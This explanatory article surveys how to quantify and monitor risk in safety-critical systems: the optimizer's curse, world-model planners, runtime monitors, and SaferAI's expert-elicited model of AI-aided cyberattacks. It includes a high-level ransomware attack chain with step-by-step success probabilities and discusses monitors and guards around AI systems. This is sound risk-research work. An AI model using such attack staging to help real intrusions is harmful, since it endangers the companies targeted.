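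The distinction also matters for self-driving cars. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but safety engineers need to know how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse, as Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. If the human drivers in the data slowed down in fog, the data understate the danger to a car that doesn't slow down. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that make the same predictions about a whole history but different predictions about an intervention, and measures how far from the observed conditions one has to go to settle which prediction is right.

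### The plan that looks safest

Even a model that has the causes right and whose errors average out to zero can mislead a planner. Suppose the owner compares 100 maintenance plans, all with a true rupture rate of 1 in 10,000 years, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed. The plan that looks safest will be the one whose risk the model understates most. On average, its estimate will be too low by 2.5 standard deviations of the model's error.

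The table shows how this grows with the number of plans. The last column assumes the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two.

| Plans compared | Average understatement for the safest-looking plan, in standard deviations | Its typical estimated rupture rate (true rate 1 in 10,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 years |
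| 3 | 0.85 | 1 in 18,000 years |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1 in 29,000 years |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1 in 57,000 years |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1 in 95,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1 in 290,000 years |

Searching more plans therefore finds larger errors. Normally distributed errors grow slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ for $n$ plans, but the growth would be faster if the model occasionally made huge mistakes. Correlation between the errors reduces the effect. If every plan's estimate used the same wrong valve rate and contained no other error, all the estimates would be wrong, but choosing among the plans would add no further understatement.

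This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*, after a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. They considered three options whose estimates each have a standard deviation of 1, and calculated how far the chosen option falls short of its estimate on average. When the options are equally good, the shortfall is 0.85. When neighbouring options differ by 1, it is 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they differ by 3, it is 0.07, and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. These figures include the changes made in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed an error in the simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

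The optimizer's curse is therefore worst when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm. An owner who only wants a good plan may not need to worry about it. But the estimated rupture rate for the chosen plan is too low even if no better plan exists, so the curse matters to an owner who has to show that the rate meets a limit.

### Correcting for the search

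One remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before choosing. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that both the 2006 paper and a similar one from the following year used *hierarchical Bayesian analysis*. This treats the true values of the options as draws from a common distribution. If they have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $x$ has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the corrected estimate is

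$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - \mu)$$

When all the plans are equally risky, $\tau$ is zero and every estimate moves all the way to the average. In general, less reliable estimates move further, which can change the ranking of the plans. For example, rupture rates might centre on 1 in 10,000 years, with a standard deviation between plans of a factor of two.

| | Familiar plan | Unfamiliar plan |
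|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 1 in 40,000 years | 1 in 160,000 years |
| One standard deviation of error | A factor of 1.4 | A factor of 4 |
| Weight on the model's estimate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Corrected estimate | 1 in 30,000 years | 1 in 17,000 years |

The unfamiliar plan looked four times safer than the familiar one before the correction, but nearly twice as risky after it. The correction removes the bias if $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are right, but the analyst has to estimate $\sigma$ for a kind of plan that nobody has tried.

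The owner can also re-evaluate the chosen plan with a second model whose errors are independent of the first model's. The second estimate is free of the curse because it played no part in the choice. This works only once, because if the owner rejects plans until one passes the second model, the choice depends on that model too and its estimate becomes subject to the curse.

### Planners and unfamiliar states

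In *model-based reinforcement learning*, a computer learns a world model from experience and uses it to choose actions. It may compare thousands of imagined futures for each decision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes how this search favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. It also reports that a model's accuracy at predicting the next step need not correlate with how well a system performs when it plans with that model.

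A planner can change a model's average error by changing which states the system enters. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) measures a model's error as the average total variation distance from reality over the states and actions that occur in use. Suppose this distance is 0.2 when a tank's pressure is above 9 bar and 0.001 otherwise. Human operators let the pressure exceed 9 bar in one step out of 10,000, so the average error is about 0.001. If a planner keeps the pressure above 9 bar half the time because that is profitable, the same model's average error rises to about 0.1, which is 100 times as large.

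The usual answer is to penalise unfamiliar states. By the earlier bound, the real probability of a harm is at most the model's probability plus the sum of the model's expected errors $\epsilon(s_t, a_t)$ at each step. A planner can treat those errors as penalties and minimise this upper limit. The limit holds for every policy at once, so it holds for whichever policy the planner chooses, however many it searches.

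However, the planner needs $\epsilon$, or something at least as large, for states it has little or no data on. Engineers often estimate it by training several networks on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. Suppose the tank's records cover 6 to 8 bar, and five networks predict the daily profit at different pressures:

| Pressure | Average predicted profit | Spread of the predictions | Profit minus twice the spread |
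|---|---|---|---|
| 7 bar | £700 | £10 | £680 |
| 8 bar | £800 | £20 | £760 |
| 11 bar | £1,100 | £300 | £500 |

The penalty changes the planner's choice from 11 bar, close to the 12 bar at which the wall bursts, to 8 bar. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If their predictions at 11 bar differed by only £50, the penalised profit would be £1,000 and the planner would still pick 11 bar.

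Researchers have built several versions of this idea for *offline* learning, in which the computer learns from a fixed set of records. MOPO, from 2020, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. MOReL, from the same year, divides states into known and unknown and penalises any imagined future that enters an unknown state. COMBO lowers its estimates of long-term reward instead of estimating uncertainty. According to Wang and colleagues, COMBO found settings where explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance. Even estimates that are well calibrated on average can mislead the planner, because it keeps selecting the most attractive-looking predictions, and those may be badly calibrated.

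A heavy penalty on uncertainty can stop a system from collecting data about unfamiliar states. COPlanner, a newer method, therefore penalises uncertainty in predicted futures but favours uncertain actions when exploring the real environment. Such exploration is reasonable for a simulated robot but not for a tank near its bursting pressure. Planners can also limit errors by predicting only a few steps ahead, but a one-month horizon is too short to predict slow failures such as a wall corroding through.

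SafeDreamer (2024) and PIGDreamer (2025) learn to predict a separate safety cost and train the system to keep it low. Both have done this in simulated tasks, but Wang and colleagues caution that this evidence depends on the learned costs and on how well the benchmarks' constraints match physical hazards. A limit on the average cost can also allow a rare disaster.

### Testing a learned simulator

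Some world models now generate whole environments, often as video, in which people or machines can act. Developers train them largely on recordings, so they may learn what usually happens next without learning what causes it.

Suppose a network trains on the tank's pressure records. After nearly every overpressure event, the pressure falls because the valve or the operator releases gas. A network that has learned only "high pressure is followed by lower pressure" would be right in 99.9% of these events. But it would contain no usable information about the safeguards, so if a planner used it to look for savings, removing both the valve and the operator would appear to leave the tank just as safe.

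An engineer can detect this only by changing the action and checking whether the prediction changes correctly. Wang and colleagues propose five properties to test, and the examples apply them to the tank.

| Property | What should happen in a simulated tank |
|---|---|
| Controllability | Opening the vent changes the predicted pressure |
| Temporal consistency | A stuck valve stays stuck until something frees it |
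| Physical consistency | Gas doesn't appear or vanish inside a sealed tank |
| Causal consistency | Muting the alarm affects the operator but not the valve |
| Counterfactual consistency | The difference between venting now and venting in ten minutes matches a physical test |

The usual video metrics can't establish these properties because they typically score only the future that happened. Inspecting a network's internal state may show that it contains the valve's position, but the engineer still has to change that position to find out whether the predictions depend on it.

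Realistic images are weak evidence that a model represents the real world. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), suggests testing whether someone can move an object, leave the scene and return to find it where they left it. When Google DeepMind released Genie 3 in 2025, the environments it generated stayed coherent for only a few minutes before objects began to shift or vanish.

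Zhang and colleagues also warn against training and testing a system in the same model. If the model understates how easily cars skid in the rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast in the rain, and will then pass a test in the same model. The same error affects both training and testing, so a high score is only weak evidence that the car will drive safely on real roads.

### Comparing simulated results with physical tests

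Engineers can check a simulator by repeating some of its scenarios with real equipment, but a single figure for how often the results match can be misleading. In a fictional example, an engineer simulates 1,000 incidents on the tank, and the simulator classes 990 as safe and 10 as dangerous. The engineer then repeats a sample of each kind on a test rig and finds that 90% of the "dangerous" results and 98% of the "safe" results were right.

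Applying those rates to all 1,000 incidents gives 9 dangerous ones that the simulator found and about 20 that it missed. It missed more than two-thirds of the dangerous incidents because it classed so many incidents as safe that a 2% error rate among them produces more misses than the number it found. If the 98% came from 49 correct results out of 50, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%, so the number missed could be from none to about 100. An engineer who wants to rely on "safe" results has to repeat many of them, even though the dangerous ones are more interesting to repeat.

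A planner needs a further test, of whether the model ranks plans correctly. Wang and colleagues recommend starting from the same state and evaluating the same set of plans in the learned model and in an independent reference, such as a physical testbed or a high-quality simulator. If $\hat\tau$ is the plan the model prefers, $\tau^*$ is the best plan according to the reference, and $U$ is the reference's measure of how good a plan is, the loss from trusting the model is

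$$U(\tau^*) - U(\hat\tau)$$

This number reflects only the errors that affect the choice of plan. It can be zero even when every plan on the list is dangerous, so the engineer also has to check that the list includes a safe one. The engineer has to check the reference too, because if the simulator and the learned model both omit corrosion, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

Wang and colleagues found no established protocol for this comparison, and few studies that measured both a model's confidence in dangerous situations and the real risk of the plans it led to. Measuring both would show whether penalties for unfamiliar states work where they matter most.

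### Benchmarks in 2026

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use. Their brief, from July 2026, describes the main ones:

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| VBench | Visual quality, smoothness and match to the prompt |
| VideoPhy, PhyGenBench | Physical common sense in generated videos |
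| WorldScore | Controllability, quality and movement in generated worlds |
| WorldModelBench | How well video generators serve as world models |
| WorldArena | Visual quality, and usefulness for training, testing and planning robot behaviour |
| LIBERO | How well robots complete simulated handling tasks |

WorldArena comes closest to testing a model as a basis for decisions. But a robot may complete its tasks dangerously, and Zhang and colleagues report that high scores can hide weak physical reasoning. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote their brief, runs World Labs, a company that makes world models. The finding has no obvious commercial benefit for the company, though the brief also argues for public investment in the field.

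Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the research literature. They divide the evidence into four levels: whether the predictions are right, whether the plans are right, what happens when the system acts, and whether it stays safe through months of use and software updates. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, and they found little direct evidence at the last level. Parmar argues that world models need the same rigour as flight-control software. His experiments with deliberate attacks suggest that results for one design may not apply to another. One step after he disturbed the input, one type of network had 2.26 times the error of a network without memory, while another type had 0.65 times the error.

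A general benchmark may be the wrong goal, since a simulator that is adequate for planning a warehouse can be useless for predicting a skid. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* responds to the HAI brief by tying validation to the intended use, as engineering standards already do for other computer models. The paper would make whoever deploys a system responsible for showing that the simulated environment is valid for that use before anyone relies on it.

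Zhang and colleagues point out that the most useful simulator of a self-driving vehicle often belongs to the manufacturer, because it depends on confidential details of the vehicle's sensors and known faults. A public agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle may therefore be unable to tell a robust shuttle from one that does well only in conditions the manufacturer chose. Zhang and colleagues recommend that someone independent choose the test conditions as well as run the tests, and that regulators keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist. A learned simulator could still help by suggesting which dangerous situations to try on a track first.

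## Checking the model while the system runs

Tests before use can't cover every condition a system will meet. An owner can still accept a model that may fail in some conditions if the failure shows up early enough for someone to act. A *runtime monitor* is a program that compares observations with a model's assumptions while the system runs.

The proof about the tank's three pressure bands assumed, for example, that the pressure cannot rise while the pump is off. Suppose the pump is off at 8.4 bar and a heater fault starts adding 0.5 bar a minute. A minute later the gauge reads 8.9 bar, which the model doesn't allow. A monitor can then open a motorised vent about six minutes before the tank would reach 12 bar and burst. If a fire adds 4 bar a minute instead, the tank bursts before the next reading.

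### Turning a proof into a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the safety proof. Their example is a water tank that holds at most $m$ litres and currently holds $x$. At least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller reads the level and sets the net inflow $f$ to a value from −1 to 1 litre per second.

1. The engineer writes a model. In it, the level changes at exactly the rate $f$, and the controller never chooses an inflow above $(m-x)/\varepsilon$.
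2. The engineer proves that the model is safe. After $t \le \varepsilon$ seconds the tank holds $x + ft$, which is at most $x + (m-x) = m$. The same argument applies to every later cycle, so the tank never overflows.
3. A theorem prover takes the question "could some run of the model lead from the last reading to this one?" and simplifies it until only arithmetic is left. Whatever it cannot prove in advance becomes a condition to check during operation.
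4. The monitor checks those conditions in every cycle. If one fails, a fallback takes over, which here means draining the tank.

With a plus sign for the new values, the conditions for the water tank are

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+ t^+, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon, \qquad x,\, x^+ \ge 0$$

Checking that the tank holds no more than $m$ litres would be simpler, but that check fails only after water has spilled.

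Comparing the last two readings can also detect a problem too late. Suppose $m$ is 1 litre, the controller acts every 2 seconds, and the tank holds 0.9 litres. The model allows an inflow of 0.05 litres per second. If a leaking supply valve adds another 0.05, the total would reach 1.1 litres by the next reading, so the tank overflows before the comparison can detect the leak. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which assumes the disturbance is at most $\delta$ and allows a command only if $x + (f+\delta)\varepsilon \le m$. With $\delta = 0.05$, it would allow no inflow in this example.

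Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a faulty controller. At 4 seconds the controller chose an unsafe inflow, and a check on its commands replaced it with draining. At 12 seconds an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 began. The commands were still correct, so checking them didn't detect the new inflow, but comparing the readings with the model did, at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small enough that draining still kept the tank from overflowing. Mitsch and Platzer also generated command checks for models of cruise control, speed limits and a ground robot, each in under half a minute. Their newer software couldn't yet produce prediction monitors.

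### What the monitor guarantees

If the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of readings so far has passed, the system is safe at the latest reading. If the prediction monitor has also passed, the system stays safe until the next reading under any disturbance up to $\delta$. Neither result requires the model to hold on other days or in other tanks, which is an advantage over validating the model in advance.

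The guarantee still depends on several assumptions. The first concerns the sensors. A real gauge is never exact, so the condition $x^+ = x + f^+t^+$ would fail in almost every cycle. The engineer has to build an allowance into the model and repeat the proof. If the gauge is wrong by at most $u$, the real flow exceeds the commanded one by at most a factor $d$, and the clock runs slow by at most a fraction $c$, the highest permitted inflow becomes

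$$\frac{m - x_s - u}{d\,\varepsilon}\,(1-c)$$

where $x_s$ is the measured level. For a half-full tank with $u = 0.05$, $d = 1.1$ and $c = 0.01$, this lowers the limit from 0.25 to 0.20, a modest price. But somebody has to establish those three figures beforehand. A gauge whose error grows slightly in each cycle could pass every comparison of neighbouring readings while ending up far outside the allowance.

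Readings must also arrive at most $\varepsilon$ seconds apart, and between readings the real system must not deviate from the model by more than the assumed amount. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the deviation could be unlimited.

The most doubtful assumption is that the fallback will work, because its proof relies on the same model that has just failed when the monitor triggers it. Draining the tank works only if the outlet opens and the unexpected inflow is less than the 1 litre per second that the outlet can carry. The fallback may also act too late. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state, and notes that a violation is recoverable in the model if the fallback acts when the violation starts. However, a monitor can react only after the violation has had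 some physical effect.

Software errors are a smaller worry. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) carried the proof through to the executable program and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proof left open whether the physical surroundings matched the model, so the monitors check this.

### Detecting a wrong probability

A single reading can contradict "the pressure cannot rise while the pump is off", but a monitor has to accumulate evidence to test "this part fails 1 time in 1,000", because any single failure is consistent with that rate. The standard method is a sequential likelihood-ratio test, introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

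Suppose the failure rate in the model is 0.001 and the analyst worries that the real rate is 0.002. The analyst starts with a ratio of 1 and, after each observation, multiplies it by the probability of that observation at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. A failure doubles the ratio, and a success multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, a reduction of about 0.1%. When the ratio reaches 100, someone who began with even odds should give odds of 100 to 1 that the rate is 0.002 rather than 0.001.

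If 0.001 is correct, the ratio has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100, however long the test runs. The analyst can therefore check the ratio after every observation, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test would produce more and more false alarms. This bound is called Ville's inequality, and *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains it in terms of a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail relies on the same kind of argument.

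If the real rate is 0.002, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

$$0.002 \ln\frac{0.002}{0.001} + 0.998 \ln\frac{0.998}{0.999} \approx 0.000387$$

per observation. Reaching $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ therefore takes about 12,000 observations on average, including about 24 failures. A test aimed at a tenfold increase needs only about 400 observations, and one aimed at a 20% increase needs about 250,000. A cleverer test wouldn't help much. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, among tests with the same error rates, Wald's original version needs the fewest observations on average. That version also has a lower threshold, at which the analyst accepts the stated rate and stops, but a monitor that runs for the life of the system leaves it out.

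If the real rate is 0.0013, a test aimed at 0.002 will probably never raise the alarm, because the likelihood ratio shrinks on average whenever the rate is below about 0.0014. The analyst can avoid this by letting the alternative depend on earlier observations. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) shows that this can be done while keeping the limit on false alarms.

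The real rate can also change after the model's rate has been right for years. After 100,000 observations at the correct rate, the ratio is so small that detecting a later doubling of the rate would take about 90,000 more observations. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy that in effect resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This makes detection much faster, but a monitor that runs long enough will raise a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes the trade-off between delay and false alarms, in which the delay for a given rate of false alarms is shorter when the old and new distributions differ more.

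For the pressure tank, even a good test can be too slow. Suppose the relief valves stick 1 time in 50, instead of the 1 in 100 that the model assumes. Detecting this takes about 1,200 overpressure events, or 12 years with 1,000 tanks. About 24 valves will have stuck by then, and since operators fail 1 time in 10, we would expect about two ruptures. Detecting a doubled failure rate takes about 24 failures, however rare they are, so the method suits failures that do no harm themselves.

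The dead-sensor wiring is harder to confirm. Each time a valve sticks and the alarm stays silent, the odds in favour of that wiring rise tenfold, so going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes two such events, and both are ruptures. A second pressure gauge would be a much better check. If one gauge reads 7 bar and the other reads zero, the owner learns during normal operation that a sensor may be dead.

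### Correcting a learned model

A robot that learns its world model from camera images has no written assumptions for a monitor to check. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the model's prediction errors instead. The world model condenses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts the next state. A second network, trained inside the world model, gives each state a safety score, and a cautious policy takes over when the score for the predicted state falls too low. The score is too high if the world model's predictions are too optimistic.

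Cao and Bansal measure the distance between each predicted state and the state that the network infers from the next image. From recent distances they set a radius $r$ around the new prediction $\hat z$, and they use the worst score inside it:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z\rVert \le r} V(z)$$

The radius grows when errors exceed it too often and can shrink when they don't. A cap on the radius, set from earlier recordings, keeps the robot from guarding against states that make no physical sense.

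Cao and Bansal first tested their method on a simulated car that had learned to drive without slippery ground and then entered a zone that made it 1.5 times as fast. A rival method, UNISafe, checks for disagreement among several predictions. Its car crashed because the predictions agreed with each other but were wrong, a weakness the previous section described in penalties based on disagreement. The car also crashed with ACoFi, which checks whether the safety score is consistent with itself. With Cao and Bansal's method, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the car steered away from the obstacle.

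In the second test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The new method had the fewest failures when the model had only its natural errors. When Cao and Bansal added delayed images or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new method but often stalled. The new method also left more tasks unfinished than before, though this is less harmful than breaking the vase.

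They then made 480 runs on a real robot arm, which replayed recorded movements to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Under familiar conditions, all the methods rescued many throws that would otherwise have missed. When the images were delayed, the new method rescued twice as many throws as the best of the other methods. Each method had only 20 failed throws to rescue in each condition, so the exact ratio is uncertain. With the extra calculation, each step took about 40 milliseconds instead of 17 or 18, which was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

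Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is loose. With their settings for the real arm, the limit for a ten-second run is about 56% of the steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble the earlier recordings, which may be false once the cautious policy starts making unfamiliar movements. For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

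*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a world model should signal where it stops being reliable by passing its uncertainty and any unsupported premises to a separate safety filter, which could accept, change or reject an action. The checks would include whether the observations are recent, whether the model applies to the situation, and whether a backup is feasible. At a left turn with a blocked view, a car might creep forward to see more, wait, or give up the turn. The paper includes no experiments. The proposal's main limit, which Ma and colleagues concede, is that better calibration cannot account for a hazard that the model has no way to represent.

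Zou adds that monitors, simulators and safety cases may each interpret a system's operating limits differently. A monitor could then check one set of limits while the safety argument depends on another. ModelPlex avoids this by deriving the monitor's checks from the proof, but learned models have no equivalent yet.

### Where monitoring is not enough

A warning is useful only if there is something safe to do next. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) uses camera images to estimate the chance that a racing car will still be on the track a few seconds later, but leaves open what the car should do when that chance is low. The choice is easy for a train, which can stop, but harder for an aircraft in flight. Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat, which is why the Fukushima reactors melted after they had shut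 down.

Some harms also become irreversible before anyone can observe them. The first cancers caused by a chemical may appear 20 years after people were exposed, too late to prevent them by withdrawing the chemical. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that recovering after a failure isn't directly applicable to systems whose failure would be irreversible, though near misses might still give early warning.

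The tank's monitor misses corrosion for a different reason. The pressure gauge gives the same readings whether the wall is thick or thin. Once corrosion has removed a third of the wall, the tank bursts at 8 bar, and every check passes until it does. ModelPlex can include a check that a quantity the model treats as constant stays constant, but only if a sensor measures that quantity. Other dangers leave the measured quantities within their limits. For example, a cracked joint might leak poisonous gas too slowly to push the pressure readings outside their allowance, and a monitor derived from a proof about bursting doesn't check for poisonous gas.

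Bloomfield and Rushby still prefer to surround AI components with simpler guards rather than try to prove the components safe, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. Their approach needs requirements clear enough for a guard to detect errors. The guard must also be able to detect what is around it, and in a self-driving car it may need machine learning to find other vehicles. If the guard has the same detection failures as the car's main system, it will miss the same pedestrians.

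Monitoring can therefore replace much of the prior validation for a warehouse robot that moves slowly, measures its own position and can stop at any moment. The engineer no longer has to show that the model predicts every movement, only that the sensors and brakes work and that nothing can go wrong faster than the robot can stop. Monitoring can't replace prior validation in this way for a new drug, a virus or a tank with an unmeasured wall. A gatekeeper for an AI system, like the one ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme first planned, would face both situations. It could let the AI system adjust a pump and reverse the change if the pressure became abnormal, but it couldn't reverse the publication of a toxin's design, so it would have to recognise that danger beforehand.

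## A hard case: the risk of cyberattacks aided by AI

The risk of AI-aided cyberattacks is hard to calculate because attackers adapt to defences. A criminal who finds one way into a company's network blocked will look for another, whereas a relief valve doesn't start failing in a new way because its owner has installed a monitor. In December 2025, researchers led by the organisation SaferAI published two papers that try to calculate this kind of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

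AI companies manage risk by testing what a model can do and adding safeguards when it passes a capability threshold. These tests don't measure how much harm the model would cause, or how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent.

### Six steps

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept nine combinations, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state.
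2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate a baseline for each factor, in which AI gives attackers no useful help.
4. Choose an indicator of AI capability, such as a benchmark score.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score. The increase over the baseline is the *uplift*.
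6. Draw random values from the experts' ranges, multiply them, and repeat to get a distribution of yearly damage in dollars.

Each draw is the product

$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

### A ransomware attack, step by step

In one scenario, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees. It gets in through flaws in their public-facing web software, copies their data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The steps come from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics from the research organisation MITRE.

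| Step | What the gang has to do | Baseline chance |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get in through the flaw | 60% |
| Execution | Run its own code inside | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Impact | Encrypt the files | 80% |
| Financial theft | Get the company to pay | About 30% |

Multiplying the first five figures gives an 11% chance of encrypting the files, and including the last gives a 3.3% chance of a ransom. Any further steps that nearly always succeed would lower both results slightly.

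In the scenario's Bayesian network, arrows run from the benchmark scores to each of these probabilities, and to the number of gangs, their attempts and the damage. If $s_i$ is success at step $i$ and $B$ is the relevant score, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Experts therefore estimate the probability of success at each step, given success at the one before. This is enough if a gang can complete a step only after completing all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may repeat steps, take them in a different order, or partly succeed at one, but they left out these possibilities to keep the number of estimates manageable.

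An expert can also easily forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a gang succeeds at each step 90% of the time against the half of companies that are badly defended, and 10% of the time against the rest. The average is 50%, and an expert who gives that answer for each of six steps implies that 1.6% of attacks succeed. The true figure is 27%, because a gang that has succeeded at one step is probably attacking a badly defended company, and so is more likely to succeed at the next.

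### A baseline without AI

The baseline comes from police reports, security companies' surveys and news coverage, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started with 700 affiliates, groups that use a larger criminal operator's ransomware and share the proceeds. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs and that 40% of those gangs went after companies of this size. Of the gangs that did, they assumed that 40% both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a 90% range from 1 to 40.

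Some of these inputs are weak. The 700 affiliates belong to eight operators, although the same appendix estimates that about 80 operators exist. The sources on data theft also conflict. Three found it in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, while another found a second form of extortion in only 41%. The researchers used 40% because it was the most directly usable figure. If they had used 80%, the estimate would be about 19 gangs.

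They estimated that an attack takes about five person-days on average, so six people working on attacks could make six attempts a week. That seemed too many for a small gang, so they assumed three a week, or about 150 a year. A separate estimate from historical records gave 350. The model's most likely value is 200, which is higher than what they call the gang's realistic capacity, and its range is 75 to 500. Combined with the range for the number of gangs, this allows 75 to 20,000 attempts a year in total, though the two ranges are unlikely to reach their extremes together.

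At the model's most likely values, each gang encrypts the files of about 22 companies a year, and about 7 of them pay. Affiliates of LockBit, once the most active ransomware operator, averaged about 3 victims a year, and RansomHub's about 6. The modeled number of paying victims roughly matches these records, but this only weakly supports the model because the researchers had already used historical records to help set the number of attempts.

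### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The researchers looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has about 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers ranked its 47 tasks with the help of a language model and had an expert check part of the ranking.

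The experts then imagined an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one. Real systems solve some hard tasks and fail easier ones. OpenAI's Codex had the best result on BountyBench that the researchers knew of, solving five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of ranks starting from 1 that added up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

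The human experts had estimates for only five tasks per benchmark, so the researchers looked for the hardest of those five that ranked within the first 14. The task they chose is 13th in the text but 16th in their table. If the table is right, their rule would have selected a much easier task.

The benchmarks also don't test whether an AI can deceive people or negotiate a ransom, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation.

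### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the uplift for the ransomware scenario, and nine accepted. For each of ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts discussed the results in an online workshop and then gave final estimates. The model weights all nine experts equally, regardless of any evidence about who estimates well.

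At the workshop, some experts thought that AI would bring in new gangs by removing technical barriers. Others replied that the main barrier is getting accepted by an operator, and that LockBit had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about ransoms. An AI that could write exploits might also negotiate well, but several experts saw no way to infer negotiating skill from a hacking benchmark.

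On average, experts whose estimates were further from the group average tended only weakly to give wider ranges, with a mean correlation of 0.38 that varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The researchers point out that agreement with the group doesn't establish accuracy, since all nine experts could be wrong.

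Collecting thousands of estimates from people for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, and asked it to answer as five invented experts, including a malware engineer and a threat-intelligence analyst. They compared the two panels on the ransomware scenario:

| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of success | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% apart |
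| Numbers of gangs and attempts, and damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Total risk | Much lower, in some cases by more than a factor of ten |
| Spread of opinion | Narrower |

The model multiplies its factors, so lowering just two estimates by 70% each reduces the total elevenfold. The close match on probabilities is only limited evidence of agreement, because both panels saw the same baseline figures and a step's success rate has little room to rise if it is already 80%. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI, even though they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

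### What the models found

With the AI systems of autumn 2025, estimated damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further for a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. All these estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, with no working safeguards. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

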